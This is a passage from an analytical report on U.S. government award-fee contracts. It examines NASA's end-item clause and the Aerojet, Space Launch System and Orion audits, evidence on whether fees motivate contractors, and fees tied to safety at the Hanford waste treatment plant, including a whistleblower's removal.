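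The Pentagon also began to use award fees less. Cost-plus-award-fee contracts fell from 40 percent of its cost-plus contracting in fiscal year 2005 to 33 percent in 2008, while the shares with fixed fees and incentive fees each rose by four percentage points. NASA tried to cut back as well. In August 2008 its deputy administrator told staff to use award fees only in limited circumstances, and from October 2009 staff needed approval from the head of procurement to use them. But in fiscal year 2012 award-fee contracts made up $7.1 billion of the $15.1 billion NASA spent on contracts, or 47 percent, almost exactly the share GAO had found for fiscal years 2002 through 2004.

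### NASA's end-item clause

NASA's contracts for finished products, such as satellites and instruments, contain a clause that makes the whole fee pool available again at the end. NASA added it to its regulations in October 1996, and people there call it the "look-back clause". It works in three steps:

1. The board scores each evaluation period, and NASA makes an interim payment. The payment cannot exceed the score or 80 percent of the period's fee, whichever is lower.
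2. When the contractor has delivered the product, officials make a final evaluation, which is meant to cover quality, total cost and schedule.
3. NASA applies the final score to the entire pool, then pays the contractor the difference or takes back any excess.

The last score replaces all the earlier ones, so the contractor's total is:

*Total award fee = final score × whole fee pool*

The clause protects the government if a product fails, but it can also raise the fee. Aerojet gained $835,470 this way, according to *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

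In December 2000 NASA awarded Aerojet a $78.6 million contract for the Advanced Technology Microwave Sounder, a satellite instrument that measures atmospheric temperature and moisture for weather forecasts. Aerojet had delays, management problems and significant cost growth. Its 20 interim scores averaged 84 percent, and for one half-year it scored 52, too low to earn any fee. In May 2012, with the instrument in orbit, NASA gave Aerojet a final score of 95 and applied it to the whole pool of $6.49 million. Aerojet thereby recovered 72 percent of the roughly $1.16 million it had missed in the interim evaluations.

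The fee-determining official gave the reasons in a letter. Trouble with a subcontractor had lowered Aerojet's scores to 40 for program management and 64 for milestones and schedule. Aerojet's senior managers then replaced the project's management team, performance improved, and the finished instrument worked flawlessly. The board therefore raised the two scores to 96 and 94.

The scores on the two criteria, 96 and 94, average to the final score of 95. The plan weighted them equally and had no separate criterion for cost, although NASA's rules required cost control to count for at least 25 percent. The auditors listed the contract's estimated cost and fee at $189 million, more than twice its original value. Some of the increase may be for work that NASA added, but without a separate cost criterion, even a large overrun would not have directly lowered the score.

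NASA had also helped Aerojet earlier. After the half-year that earned nothing, the next one was heading for a "poor" rating too. NASA merged that period with the following one instead of giving a second zero, scored the combined year at 86.5 percent and paid $647,466. The auditors thought half of that was excessive. Without it, Aerojet would have earned about 77 percent of the available money in its interim evaluations. NASA also merged periods for Orbital Sciences, which was building the Glory research satellite. The merged period scored 62, one point above the minimum for any fee, and the auditors objected to $353,130 of the payment.

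### Is that rollover?

NASA's head of procurement argued that the final evaluation under an end-item contract does not move unearned fee, because the contractor neither earns nor loses any fee before then and interim payments are provisional. He also warned that using the final evaluation only to reduce the fee would make every interim score final and weaken the incentive to deliver a good product.

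NASA OIG replied that this put form over substance. Aerojet had received a second chance at fee it had missed, which the FAR bans. The Aerojet contract and the letters from the fee-determining official also undercut NASA's argument, because they described the interim amounts as "earned". NASA had cited a GAO follow-up that found no rollover in NASA's contracts. But the GAO auditors told the inspector general that they had looked at only seven contracts, apparently all for services, and had checked only for an explicit rollover clause.

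The inspector general is right about a project that succeeds, but the comparison with rollover leaves out the risk to the contractor. Rollover at the Pentagon could only add to a contractor's fee, while NASA's clause can take all of it away. Suppose that, under the hypothetical contract with a $20 million pool, the contractor's first five half-years are satisfactory and pay 50 percent, and its later ones score 95. The final product then either works and scores 95, or fails and scores zero.

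| How the fee is settled | Total fee if the product works | Total fee if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal periods, each score final | $14.5 million | $12.6 million |
| Pentagon rule, with 40 percent held for the final evaluation | $16.0 million | $8.4 million |
| NASA's end-item clause | $19.0 million | Nothing |

The clause gives the contractor the strongest reason to deliver a working product but the weakest reason to perform well along the way, at least if the final evaluators excuse poor performance in the early years, as they did for Aerojet. The Pentagon's holdback falls in between. The inspector general suggested that NASA also set aside a fixed percentage of the pool for the end, but NASA refused, saying that this would not be in its best interest.

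The inspector general found that only one of 22 end-item contracts had criteria for the final evaluation, and one contractor said it did not understand how NASA arrived at its final score. NASA rejected a recommendation to require such criteria, saying its rules already covered the point. If the final score gave real weight to total cost and schedule, a contractor with a large overrun could not recover the fee it had missed just by delivering something that worked.

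Without such criteria, evaluators may just reward technical success. Many NASA staff had told the inspector general in an earlier audit that people forgive a mission's overruns once it produces good science. This attitude is known inside the agency as "Hubble Psychology," after the space telescope. James Gill had made the same point about GPS.

Evidence that the clause raises fees is still limited. Only three of the end-item contracts in the audit had reached a final evaluation, and the auditors questioned the result on one. NASA signed the Aerojet contract nine years before the FAR banned rollover, so the case is better evidence of how the clause works than of a violation.

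### What else the 2013 audit found

The inspector general drew the 45 contracts at random from 186 award-fee contracts active in fiscal years 2009 through 2011, and reviewed 502 evaluation periods. The contracts had a combined value of about $44.3 billion.

In 26 of the contracts, contracting officers miscalculated payments made before the final decision by a total of $66.4 million, but NASA could correct these errors before the contracts ended. The auditors identified only $2.4 million in excessive fees from poor evaluation practices.

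That total is small partly because the auditors mostly looked for breaches of specific rules. For instance, NASA's standard for an "excellent" rating required a contractor to be under cost, on or ahead of schedule, and technically outstanding. Northrop Grumman received "excellent" scores of 94, 93 and 91 on the James Webb Space Telescope, even though its technical work was only "very good" in two of those periods and the company was over budget in one. The auditors lowered each score only to the top of the "very good" range, so they questioned just $169,499. The figure could have been much larger if they had asked whether "very good" was too generous.

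The most obvious failure was in a fire and emergency services contract with Wackenhut. NASA did not appoint a board or a fee-determining official until more than 13 months after the work began, so nobody evaluated Wackenhut's work in the first two periods. Officials later paid Wackenhut the full fee for both periods, a total of $417,727.

NASA also did little to meet a FAR requirement to collect data on whether award fees work. It set up a database in which contracting officers had to explain how the fee had motivated the contractor, but 143 of the 245 entries did not meet the requirements. One officer wrote that the contractor was "actively pursuing high numerical scores", without saying what had improved. The database included only a third of the periods in the auditors' sample that should have been entered.

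### The Space Launch System and Orion

NASA's contract with Boeing for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket for sending astronauts beyond low Earth orbit, is a better test of the new rules. NASA awarded the contract in 2012, after adopting the FAR's rating scale. Boeing was to build two core stages, which hold the rocket's main fuel tanks, and later a more powerful upper stage.

By August 2018 Boeing had spent $5.3 billion without delivering any of the stages. In *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018), NASA OIG projected that costs would reach at least $8.9 billion through 2021, double the original plan, and said that the first core stage was two and a half years late. It blamed mainly Boeing's poor performance. The scores for the main development work were as follows.

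| Evaluation period | Fee available | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to September 2013 | $50.5 million | 92 | Excellent |
| October 2013 to June 2014 | $65.0 million | 93 | Excellent |
| July 2014 to February 2015 | $50.0 million | 79 | Very good |
| March to October 2015 | $39.5 million | 90 | Very good |
| November 2015 to September 2016 | $17.7 million | 93 | Excellent |
| October 2016 to September 2017 | $28.4 million | 86 | Very good |

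Boeing earned about $254 million of the $285 million in award fee available on the contract, or 89 percent. The $31 million it lost was less than 1 percent of the roughly $4 billion cost increase. The new scale also gave one score, a 79, a better label than the "good" it would have received on NASA's old scale.

The score of 93 for the year ending in September 2016 is the hardest to understand. In May of that year, NASA added almost $1 billion to the contract with minimal changes to the work and delayed the first launch by seven months. Boeing may have been doing well against the revised plan, just as a contractor on the F/A-22 could meet the latest of the program's many baselines. But "excellent" is supposed to mean that the contractor met the contract's overall cost and schedule requirements, both of which NASA had just relaxed.

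Evaluators also had poor information about cost. NASA paid for the two core stages and the upper stage under a single line of the contract, so it could not tell what each one cost. In July 2018 a NASA technical monitor judged that the first core stage was 48 percent complete, when the plan called for 83 percent.

The same contract also let Boeing earn a set fee, with no judgment involved, for each delivery it made by a target date. Through August 2018 it had met four of nine milestones and collected $6.5 million of the $19 million available, or 34 percent. The gap between 34 percent and 89 percent is the clearest sign in these audits that the scores were generous, because the contractor and the contract were the same. The gap is not an exact measure of that generosity, because a board can and should make allowance for events like the tornado that damaged the factory in 2017, and a fixed delivery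 date does not.

NASA OIG concluded that NASA had inflated Boeing's scores, and it questioned nearly $64 million of the award fees. Without that money, Boeing would still have received about two-thirds of what was available, more than the FAR allows for satisfactory work. The auditors also recommended that the officials who directly monitored Boeing's work resume giving their own ratings, such as "excellent" or "satisfactory". NASA rejected this recommendation but accepted the other six.

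Boeing blamed part of the delay on the government, telling the inspector general that NASA had underfunded the work in 2015. The auditors found that Boeing had received only $53 million less than it requested that year, and about $200 million more than NASA thought necessary in 2016. Boeing made a stronger case to GAO, which published it in *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2019). After the design was supposedly settled, NASA issued three significant updates to its estimates of the stresses the rocket would have to withstand, and some of them forced Boeing to redo work. NASA officials answered that they had updated the estimates as launch conditions became clearer.

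GAO also looked at Lockheed Martin's contract for Orion, the crew capsule that flies on the rocket. It found that NASA had paid more than $200 million in award fees on the two contracts from 2014 to 2018 while both programs fell behind schedule and ran over budget. SpacePolicyOnline reported in *GAO Blasts NASA For Understating Cost Growth on SLS/Orion, NASA Shoots Back* that Boeing received 81 percent of the available award fee and Lockheed Martin received 93 percent.

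Boards had again paid the worse-performing program somewhat less. GAO calculated that development costs for the rocket had grown 29 percent, while NASA reported 14.7 percent because it had moved $782 million of costs to later flights without lowering the original budget to match. Orion's costs had grown 5.6 percent. NASA's lower figure would have made Boeing's cost control look better, though GAO did not say whether the board used it.

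GAO recommended that NASA rethink its incentives while renegotiating both contracts. Government Executive (2019) quoted GAO as saying the programs had reached a point where "it may be possible to determine more objective targets". NASA agreed to reconsider, and Klotz's *NASA Looking To Rein In SLS-Orion Award Fees* reported that both companies would face tougher award-fee standards. GAO testified to Congress that September that award fees "did not result in desired outcomes" on SLS and Orion.

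A contractor can also recover fee after the scoring is over, as Northrop Grumman did in a later dispute. The company, which builds the rocket's boosters, filed a request for equitable adjustment (a formal claim that the government owes a contractor more money) over its award fees. NASA paid $24.5 million to settle, and NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023) questioned that payment. The auditors blamed inadequate procurement management at Marshall Space Flight Center, where officials responsible for four booster and engine contracts had too few staff, too little experience and limited opportunities to review the contract documents.

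## Do award fees improve contractors' work?

Auditors have mostly asked whether contractors that perform worse receive smaller fees, which is a separate question from whether the prospect of a fee improves their work. An award-fee board could score every half-year accurately and change nothing, because the contractor would have done the same work for a fixed fee. Or a board could pay 95 percent of the available fee every time, while its regular reviews pushed the contractor's managers to fix problems they would otherwise have ignored.

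To know whether award fees improve contractors' work, someone has to estimate how the work would have gone without the fee. The Pentagon never tried to do this, and the database that NASA built for the purpose was mostly unusable. The remaining evidence consists of the opinions of people in the contracting system, a few cases in which officials changed the fee, and statistical comparisons of contract types.

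### What officials and contractors believed

Officials interviewed for GAO's 2005 audit thought incentive provisions had improved performance on an estimated 77 percent of award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. On award-fee contracts, they cited more responsive or attentive contractor management as evidence, and some reported improvement even when the program had not achieved the desired results.

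These officials saw the work up close, so their view deserves some weight. But responsiveness was a criterion in many award-fee plans, so the officials may have noticed contractors being responsive because it earned them fees. The fees would then have changed how contractors behaved, but not necessarily improved cost, schedule or the quality of the product.

Contractors made smaller claims for award fees than officials did. In research that GAO summarized, they said that the fees motivated them to some extent but did not significantly increase performance by themselves. For GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017), auditors interviewed representatives of two contractors whose contracts combined several incentives. One company saw the technical incentives as a chance to "make up" what it had "lost" on the cost incentive. The other said that its schedule fee, worth less than half as much as the fees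 for cost or technical performance, was not a primary reason for keeping to the schedule. Neither had a precise method for trading one incentive off against another. The contractors' accounts are more persuasive than the officials' because companies benefit from the belief that fees work.

### Why future business can matter more than the fee

Since the 1960s, researchers have doubted how well profit motivates contractors. In 2005 GAO cited a 1964 Harvard book by Frederic Scherer, a 1968 RAND study by Irving Fisher and its own 1987 review of fixed-price incentive contracts. According to GAO's summary of this research, incentive fees did not consistently motivate contractors to control costs, partly because contractors had other motives. Winning future government contracts could matter more to them than extra profit on the current one.

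This research was about incentive fees, under which a contractor can calculate what each dollar of overrun will cost it. If those fees did not reliably change contractors' behavior, a board's judgment seems unlikely to improve cost control. An award fee could still influence things that a cost formula does not measure, such as how quickly a contractor reports a problem.

Future business may matter so much because production contracts are more profitable than development contracts and tend to come in a long series with little competition. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014 Annual Report* (2014) examined 166 contracts on major weapons programs, half for development and half for production. Weighted by spending, the median final profit was 6 percent of the price in development and 12 percent in production. The department thought contractors were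 often willing to accept a low profit on development to "win the franchise" as the only producer.

Suppose the $200 million development contract, with its $20 million fee pool, leads to $2 billion in production orders. At a 12 percent margin, production would earn the contractor $240 million, while a ten-point cut in one half-year's award-fee score would cost it $200,000. The contractor has a strong reason to get the system into production whatever the board decides, and a much weaker reason to earn the last few points of its score.

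The department also found that contractors with longer delays in development later earned lower margins in production, about half a percentage point for each year of delay. On $2 billion of orders, each year of delay would mean $10 million less profit. But the finding comes from only seven pairs of contracts, and the department did not know whether contractors were aware of the pattern. If they weren't, it could not have motivated them.

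### The Airborne Laser

In 1996 the Air Force began developing a laser that would fly in a modified Boeing 747 and destroy ballistic missiles shortly after launch. It expected to spend $2.5 billion on development and to field the system in 2006. By August 2001 the estimate had risen to $3.7 billion, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002).

Once officials tied the fee to a successful demonstration by December 2004, the contractor went from earning 95 percent of the available money to earning none. The fee now matched performance, but the contractor had still missed the deadline despite the chance to earn $73.6 million.

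GAO's *Case Study 27* suggests why. It found that the prime contractor's costs had nearly doubled, mainly because the program "did not adequately plan for and could not fully anticipate" the complexity of the system. A larger reward can make engineers work harder, but they still cannot meet an unrealistic schedule.

On February 10, 2010, more than five years after the deadline, the aircraft destroyed a missile in flight (Defense Daily, *Historic ABL Program Winds Down, Aircraft Heads to Storage*). Technical problems delayed later tests, and one failed because of a software fault. Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought a usable weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful, according to AVweb's *No Giant Flying Anti-Missile Laser Jet*. The Pentagon ended the program after nearly 16 years and $5 billion, according to Altair's *Koniec programu ABL* (2011), and the aircraft went into storage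 in February 2012.

People still disagreed about whether the program had worked. A Missile Defense Agency spokeswoman told the Arizona Daily Star that the program had achieved its goals and that the agency lacked the money to keep flying. *Coming not so soon to a theater near you*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that the laser never met any of its primary specifications. Both can be right, since the aircraft proved that an airborne laser could destroy a missile but did not give the military a weapon it could use. If the deadline had been February 2010, the contractor could have earned the full fee for successfully demonstrating a system that the Pentagon did not buy.

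### A price on each missile test

The Missile Defense Agency set stricter terms for the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense interceptor than for the Airborne Laser. The interceptor's contractor would earn $25 million for a hit and give back $15 million for a miss, so it could end up owing money, whereas the Airborne Laser's contractor could lose only a fee it had not yet received.

The difference between a hit and a miss was therefore $40 million per test. On average, a contractor that expected to succeed three times in eight would break even, and one that expected to succeed four times in five would gain $17 million per test. These terms gave the company a good reason to find faults before a launch. The company might also have been tempted to ask for more time or an easier target, so the officials who set the test conditions would still have had to use judgment.

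The first test had not yet happened when GAO described the arrangement in 2005. The result could not have proved much about motivation, since a hit might have happened without the money and a miss might have had a cause that no incentive could have removed. By 2005 the contractor had also received $275 million in award fees that depended on officials' judgment.

### How formula fees fared

GAO's 2005 sample included 27 contracts that had incentive fees but no award fees. On 14 of these (52 percent), contractors had exceeded the target price or officials expected them to. The worst example was the Navy's LPD 17 transport ship, which officials expected to exceed its $644 million target price by at least 139 percent, or about $895 million. A contractor making upgrade kits for the P-3C patrol aircraft delivered only 13 of 50 before the contract's funding ran out.

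These contractors generally earned less as a result, which is an advantage over award fees. But we cannot tell from the 14 overruns how much larger they would have been without the formula. When the Army's chemical-weapons project missed its milestone, the Pentagon blamed unforeseen technical difficulties that no contract language could have prevented.

Another weakness of cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts is that the incentive disappears when an overrun becomes very large. In the earlier example with a target cost of $200 million, the fee reaches its $6 million minimum at a cost of $230 million, a 15 percent overrun. If the cost then rises to $400 million, the contractor still receives $6 million and the government pays the entire additional cost. Fixed-price incentive contracts avoid this problem by setting a ceiling price, above which the contractor pays.

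The clearest success in GAO's sample was the first small production run of the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile, on which the Pentagon saved $42 million. Officials credited a cost model they had developed on the previous contract. The formula probably worked because they already knew what the missile should cost.

Formula contracts did better in GAO's 2017 review. Of 21 contracts and task orders whose costs it could compare with a target, officials expected 15 to come in at or below target. Total costs for the portions covered by incentives were about 5 percent, or $30 million, below target. But the sample was not representative. It covered work that the Pentagon awarded from fiscal year 2011 onward and reported complete by the end of fiscal year 2015, which would exclude most long development programs. Seven of the 21 finished within 1 percent of target, so much of this work was probably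 easy to estimate.

Schedule and technical incentives were harder to assess. Officials reported good overall results on 13 of the 15 contracts that combined them with cost incentives, but GAO could not isolate the effect of any one incentive. In one case, the Navy paid a contractor $479,203 for holding its initial design review on time. The contractor later proved unable to do the work, and the Navy never received the system it wanted.

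### The Pentagon's comparisons of contract types

Between 2013 and 2016, the Pentagon published annual statistical reports on its acquisition system. The first analyzed 873 development and early production contracts on major programs from 1970 to 2011 and found no relationship between performance and whether a contract had a fixed price or reimbursed costs. Frank Kendall, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, said fixed-price contracting was no magic bullet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Releases First Annual Report on Defense Acquisition* (2013).

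For the 2014 report, the Department of Defense tested whether contractors' final profit depended on their performance. With all contract types taken together, neither cost growth nor delay predicted the final profit margin across 81 development contracts, mostly begun in 2000 or later. The result was the same across 81 production contracts.

The department then compared contracts by the type of incentive. The table gives median cost growth after inflation on major weapons programs.

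| Contract type | Development | First small production runs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula incentive | 14% (33 contracts) | −2% (28 contracts) |
| Award fee, fixed fee, cost sharing and other | 27% (44 contracts) | 143% (4 contracts) |
| Firm fixed price | 39% (6 contracts) | −0.3% (11 contracts) |

In development, costs grew about half as much on formula contracts as on the group that included award fees, and contractors on formula contracts earned slightly lower margins. Kendall's office concluded that when a contract rewards cost control through a predetermined formula, "vendors respond". It thought award fees were weaker because they also covered other factors and because officials could change the criteria during the contract. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* cited the figures in support of using more formula incentives.

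The table does not show a separate result for award fees because the department pooled them with fixed fees and other types. If fixed-fee contracts had the largest overruns, award-fee contracts might have done nearly as well as formula contracts. The 143 percent figure comes from only four contracts. The department also noted that the contractors with the highest cost growth in development received at least two-thirds of their dollars through cost-plus-award-fee contracts, but it could not determine the cause.

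### Award fees go to the hardest work

Federal rules allow an award fee only where officials cannot set workable targets in advance. Such work is likely to be new, complicated or poorly defined, which also tends to make costs grow. Award-fee contracts should therefore look worse than formula contracts even if the fees had no effect.

Formula contracts can show lower cost growth than award-fee contracts just because they are used for easier work. Suppose costs always grow 5 percent on easy work and 30 percent on hard work, whatever the contract type. If 80 percent of formula contracts are for easy work and 80 percent of award-fee contracts are for hard work, costs grow an average of 10 percent on formula contracts and 25 percent on award-fee contracts. The contract type has no effect in this example, yet the 15-point difference is larger than the 13-point gap in the Pentagon's development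 figures.

The department made this argument about fixed-price contracts in the same 2014 report. It explained that they had lower cost growth than cost-reimbursement contracts because officials mostly used them in lower-risk situations, especially production. It did not apply the same caution to its finding about formulas, although officials can write a cost formula only if they have a reasonable idea of the cost. Comparing development contracts only with each other removes only some of the difference in risk, because development includes both upgrading a familiar radar and putting a laser in a 747.

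A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, apparently reached a similar view in 2009. According to the National Defense Industrial Association's *Contract Type*, the study found that contracts with incentive fees generally had less cost growth, but that using more of them would not improve results for the Pentagon. The association had an interest in that finding because it represents contractors, who bear more of the cost risk under formula contracts. Still, the finding is what one would expect if officials were already using formulas where they fit.

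Award fees were popular for weapons development in the 1990s, and the Pentagon later moved toward formula-based fees. A comparison of the two types may therefore also partly reflect differences in budgets and policies between the periods. The Department of Defense's *DoD Performance of Defense Acquisition System Annual Report 2016* (2016) treated the funding climate and broad acquisition reforms as separate influences on cost growth.

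Officials could learn more by randomly assigning fee types to similar contracts, perhaps for base maintenance or other routine services, where mistakes would do little harm. By fiscal year 2015, the Pentagon was already using award fees mostly for services. Such a trial could test whether a board's judgment changes a contractor's work at all, though it would not settle whether award fees help on a new satellite.

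In 2015 the Defense Department stopped collecting twice-yearly data on incentives worth more than $50 million. Officials told GAO that the work was burdensome and that the department did not use the information. In 2017 the department agreed to identify what data it needed and to start collecting it.

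## What happened when the fee covered safety?

Cost overruns eventually show up in a program's accounts, so auditors can later check whether a board's score for cost control made sense. Safety is harder to check. A contractor can design a nuclear plant badly and still have a perfect safety record for years, because the plant holds nothing dangerous until it opens. To reward safety before then, officials have to base the fee on a substitute, such as a finished test, a signed approval or a low injury count.

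### A deadline for the mixing problem at Hanford

The Hanford nuclear site in Washington State produced two-thirds of the nation's plutonium during World War II and the Cold War, and about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste remain there in underground tanks. In December 2000 the Department of Energy (DOE) hired Bechtel National to design and build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. The cost-reimbursement contract was worth $4.3 billion, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at the Hanford Site* (2020). By 2012 the price had reached $12.2 billion.

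Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology for the plant from 2003 until July 2010. He worked for URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor, and described the fee dispute to a Senate subcommittee. According to Tamosaitis (2011), in *Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, the two companies split the project's profits equally, so URS gained from any fee Bechtel earned.

The waste is a slurry about as thick as ketchup. If the plant's vessels do not keep it moving, plutonium particles could settle and start a nuclear chain reaction, or trapped hydrogen could explode. Many of the vessels sit in sealed rooms called black cells, where nobody can inspect or repair them once the plant is running, so the engineers have to get the mixing right before the plant opens.

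In 2006 a panel of outside experts listed 28 technical issues with the design. By late 2009, Tamosaitis said, mixing was the only one still open, and the project had just missed a September 30 deadline to close it. The new deadline was June 30, 2010. He said "closure" was an administrative term on the project and that major technical problems could remain after an issue was closed.

According to Tamosaitis, in March 2010 the Energy Department made about $5 million of that half-year's award fee all-or-nothing, and Bechtel would get it only if the department approved the closure of the mixing issue. He put the whole fee for the period at about $6 million. The department's fee records list $6.3 million for each half-year, so roughly four-fifths of the fee depended on one decision.

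Tamosaitis said that, besides the fee, $50 million in extra funding from Congress was at risk, and that nobody at the department wanted to tell the Secretary of Energy that the project had missed the date twice. If he was right, the officials who decided on closure wanted the same answer as the contractor. An award fee is supposed to protect the government by letting its officials withhold payment, but it offers weak protection when doing so would hurt them too.

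That spring Don Alexander, a scientist at the Energy Department, warned that heavy solids could settle in the vessels. Tamosaitis investigated and recommended more testing, but a national laboratory reported in June that none was needed. Tamosaitis alleged that Bechtel had pressed the laboratory to say so. Alexander was the only member of the review team to object to closing the issue on June 30. Managers then closed it except for the point he had raised. The department signed the closure in August, and Bechtel received nearly $5 million.

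Tamosaitis had meanwhile submitted a list of nearly 50 open issues, most about mixing, that included a recommendation for large-scale tests. On July 2 URS managers took his badge and had him escorted off the project. He kept his job but said he spent about a year in a basement office with no meaningful work.

### What investigators and courts established

Tamosaitis was suing both companies and the Energy Department when he testified, so his account needs checking. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that can make recommendations but not enforce them, confirmed the basic sequence in June 2011. In the findings that Tamosaitis quoted, the board wrote that he had raised safety concerns about mixing at a managers' meeting on July 1 (he remembered it as June 30) and that the project abruptly removed him the next day. The board concluded that his removal "sent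 a strong message" to other employees.

The board also found that managers had discouraged or opposed expressions of technical dissent, "especially those affecting schedule or budget". This fits his claim that the deadline mattered more than the engineering. But none of the findings he quoted mentions the fee, and the board did not say that anyone removed him to protect it. The Energy Department initially disputed the board's conclusions, relying on its own 2010 review, although that review had found employees who feared retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

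The reason Tamosaitis lost his position was never settled. He testified that a URS manager had attributed the decision to Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, and Dale Knutson, the Energy Department's project director. The companies offered explanations including that his job was over and that one of his emails had upset important customers. In a sworn declaration of February 2011, Knutson denied directing either company to take any specific action toward Tamosaitis. Tamosaitis later said that evidence from the lawsuits contradicted Knutson's denial.

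Tamosaitis's complaint alleged that Bechtel had falsely claimed to meet the June 30 requirements for a $6 million fee, but the courts did not settle the matter either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Remand* (2011) sent the case back to state court. The judge treated the allegations as true only to decide whether the complaint stated a plausible claim, and did not find that Bechtel had lied.

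A separate suit against Bechtel was dismissed, according to *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015) in the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. URS settled with Tamosaitis for $4.1 million in August 2015, about a year before the scheduled trial. AECOM, which had bought URS, strongly denied retaliation and said it settled to avoid litigation costs. A payment that large suggests the company saw a real chance of losing, but it is not an admission or a verdict.

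In November 2016 Bechtel and URS's successor also agreed to pay $125 million, without admitting liability, to settle federal allegations that they had charged for work at the plant that did not meet nuclear quality standards and had misused federal money for lobbying. Tamosaitis was one of the whistleblowers who brought the case.

The plant's later history is the best evidence on the mixing question. By 2012 the project was planning large-scale tests in response to the safety board's December 2010 recommendation on mixing. In August 2012 the Energy Department told Bechtel to stop engineering and construction on two of the plant's main facilities until it had reduced the technical risks, which included unresolved problems with mixing and hydrogen.

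The department had paid to close an issue that helped stop construction two years later. That does not show that anyone acted dishonestly, since a competent engineer might have accepted the design in 2010 and expected to refine it. But the fee depended on whether officials signed the closure by a certain date, not on whether the vessels would mix the waste.

### The $15 million vessel

Bechtel had also collected large fees for delivering the plant's vessels. In 2003 and 2005 the Energy Department paid it two incentive fees of $15 million each, according to DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's $12.2 Billion Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012). The department soon regretted the first one:

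1. On February 11, 2004, it wrote to Bechtel that nobody had fully examined the welds on the vessel, as the contract required. It asked for the $15 million back by February 20 and threatened to deduct the money from Bechtel's next invoice.
2. On February 18 Bechtel replied that it disagreed with many of the department's points and proposed talks.
3. On July 12 Bechtel sent a letter to close out the open issues on the vessel.

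Eight years later the auditors found no record that Bechtel had repaid the money or that the department had deducted it. The department agreed in 2012 to resolve the matter.

The inspector general called the vessel "defective" in the audit's summary, but the details show only that it did not conform to the contract, because some welds had not been examined and its quality records were inadequate. Nobody had shown that a weld would fail. Still, the plant has to run for 40 years without repairs to vessels in black cells, and test records are the main evidence that their welds are sound.

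The auditors examined seven vessels and found weld-test records missing for two and other records incomplete for six. Bechtel had stationed 16 inspectors at its suppliers' shops, and none was qualified to interpret weld tests. The department's managers correctly answered that the rules did not require this qualification. When the vessels arrived at Hanford, Bechtel's staff looked for damage and checked that the paperwork had the expected number of pages.

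A fee for delivering and installing a vessel is easy to administer because anyone can see whether the vessel is installed. But it also encourages the contractor to install the vessel quickly, and a bad weld is much harder to fix after installation. The second $15 million covered four vessels, one of which also lacked adequate records. Under the terms that applied by then, the department could not recover a fee once a nonconforming vessel was installed. NASA's clause for satellites, which keeps the whole fee at risk until the final evaluation, would have left the department in a stronger position.

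### Putting a price on safety culture

Since 2009 the plant's contract has included an award fee with no base fee. The plan for the first half of 2012 gave safety culture its own criterion and split the $6.3 million pool equally between project management and cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Award Fee Determination for Period 2012-A* (2012) lists the scores for the project management half. The dollar amounts below follow from the weights and scores.

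| Criterion | Weight | Score | Fee available | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety and quality culture | 25% | 65 | $787,500 | $511,875 |
| Engineering | 20% | 5 | $630,000 | $31,500 |
| Nuclear safety, technical work | 20% | 45 | $630,000 | $283,500 |
| Startup and commissioning | 15% | 70 | $472,500 | $330,750 |
| Contract management, construction and procurement | 10% | 64 | $315,000 | $201,600 |
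| Worker safety and health | 5% | 85 | $157,500 | $133,875 |
| Quality management | 5% | 50 | $157,500 | $78,750 |

Bechtel earned 49.9 percent of the management half and 49.2 percent of the cost half, for a total of $3.12 million. The board was not lenient by Pentagon and NASA standards. It gave engineering a 5 because Bechtel had not resolved major technical issues and had responded poorly to serious findings, including one that it lacked a program for managing design and safety. Bechtel had rated itself one or two levels higher in several areas.

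Yet the board's score of 5 for the plant's engineering was officially "satisfactory", because that label covers anything from 1 to 50 percent on the federal scale. Someone who saw only the label would not know that the score was close to zero.

Bechtel earned a score of 65 for safety culture, in the "good" range, mostly for things it had organized. Officials praised the quality of its improvement plan, which arrived 24 days late, and its training of more than 300 managers and supervisors. They had significant concerns about its system for correcting problems, and wrote that the long-term effect of its new tools for measuring the culture was still to be determined.

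A plan and a training course can help, but they don't show whether an engineer could now object to a design without losing his position. Russo, whom Tamosaitis blamed for his removal, was still Bechtel's project director and had delivered some of the training. Confidential surveys or a count of objections that changed a decision would have been better evidence.

Evidence of retaliation can also emerge long after the board has paid the fee. Walter Ford, a millwright at the plant, lost his job in a round of layoffs in November 2011. In 2015, almost three years after the board had scored Bechtel's safety culture, the Labor Department concluded that his whistleblowing had contributed to his layoff. It issued a preliminary order for Bechtel to pay him $25,000 plus back pay. Bechtel disagreed and said a full review would show no retaliation.

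### What the yearly scores can tell an outsider

Officials later scored Bechtel once a year. The table combines the Energy Department's announcements with ExchangeMonitor's reports.

| Period | Share of available award fee | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2012 | 50% | $3.1 million |
| October 2015 to September 2016 | 71% | Just over $7 million |
| 2018 | 48% | $3.8 million |
| 2019 | 64% | $5.0 million |
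| 2020 | 70% | $5.5 million |
| 2021 | 74% | $5.8 million |
| 2022 | 83% | $6.5 million |
| 2023 | 92% | $9.5 million |
| 2024 | 95% | $14.2 million |

The percentages cannot show whether the plant became much safer between 2018 and 2024, because they average safety with schedule, procurement and cost. An average can hide a weak area. ExchangeMonitor's *Bechtel Gets Mostly Positive Notes on WTP in ’16 Fee Award* (2017) reports that Bechtel's 71 percent overall score included only 50 percent for each of three management criteria: quality assurance, quality documentation and nuclear safety. Bechtel earned 85 percent in the part covering cost and schedule.

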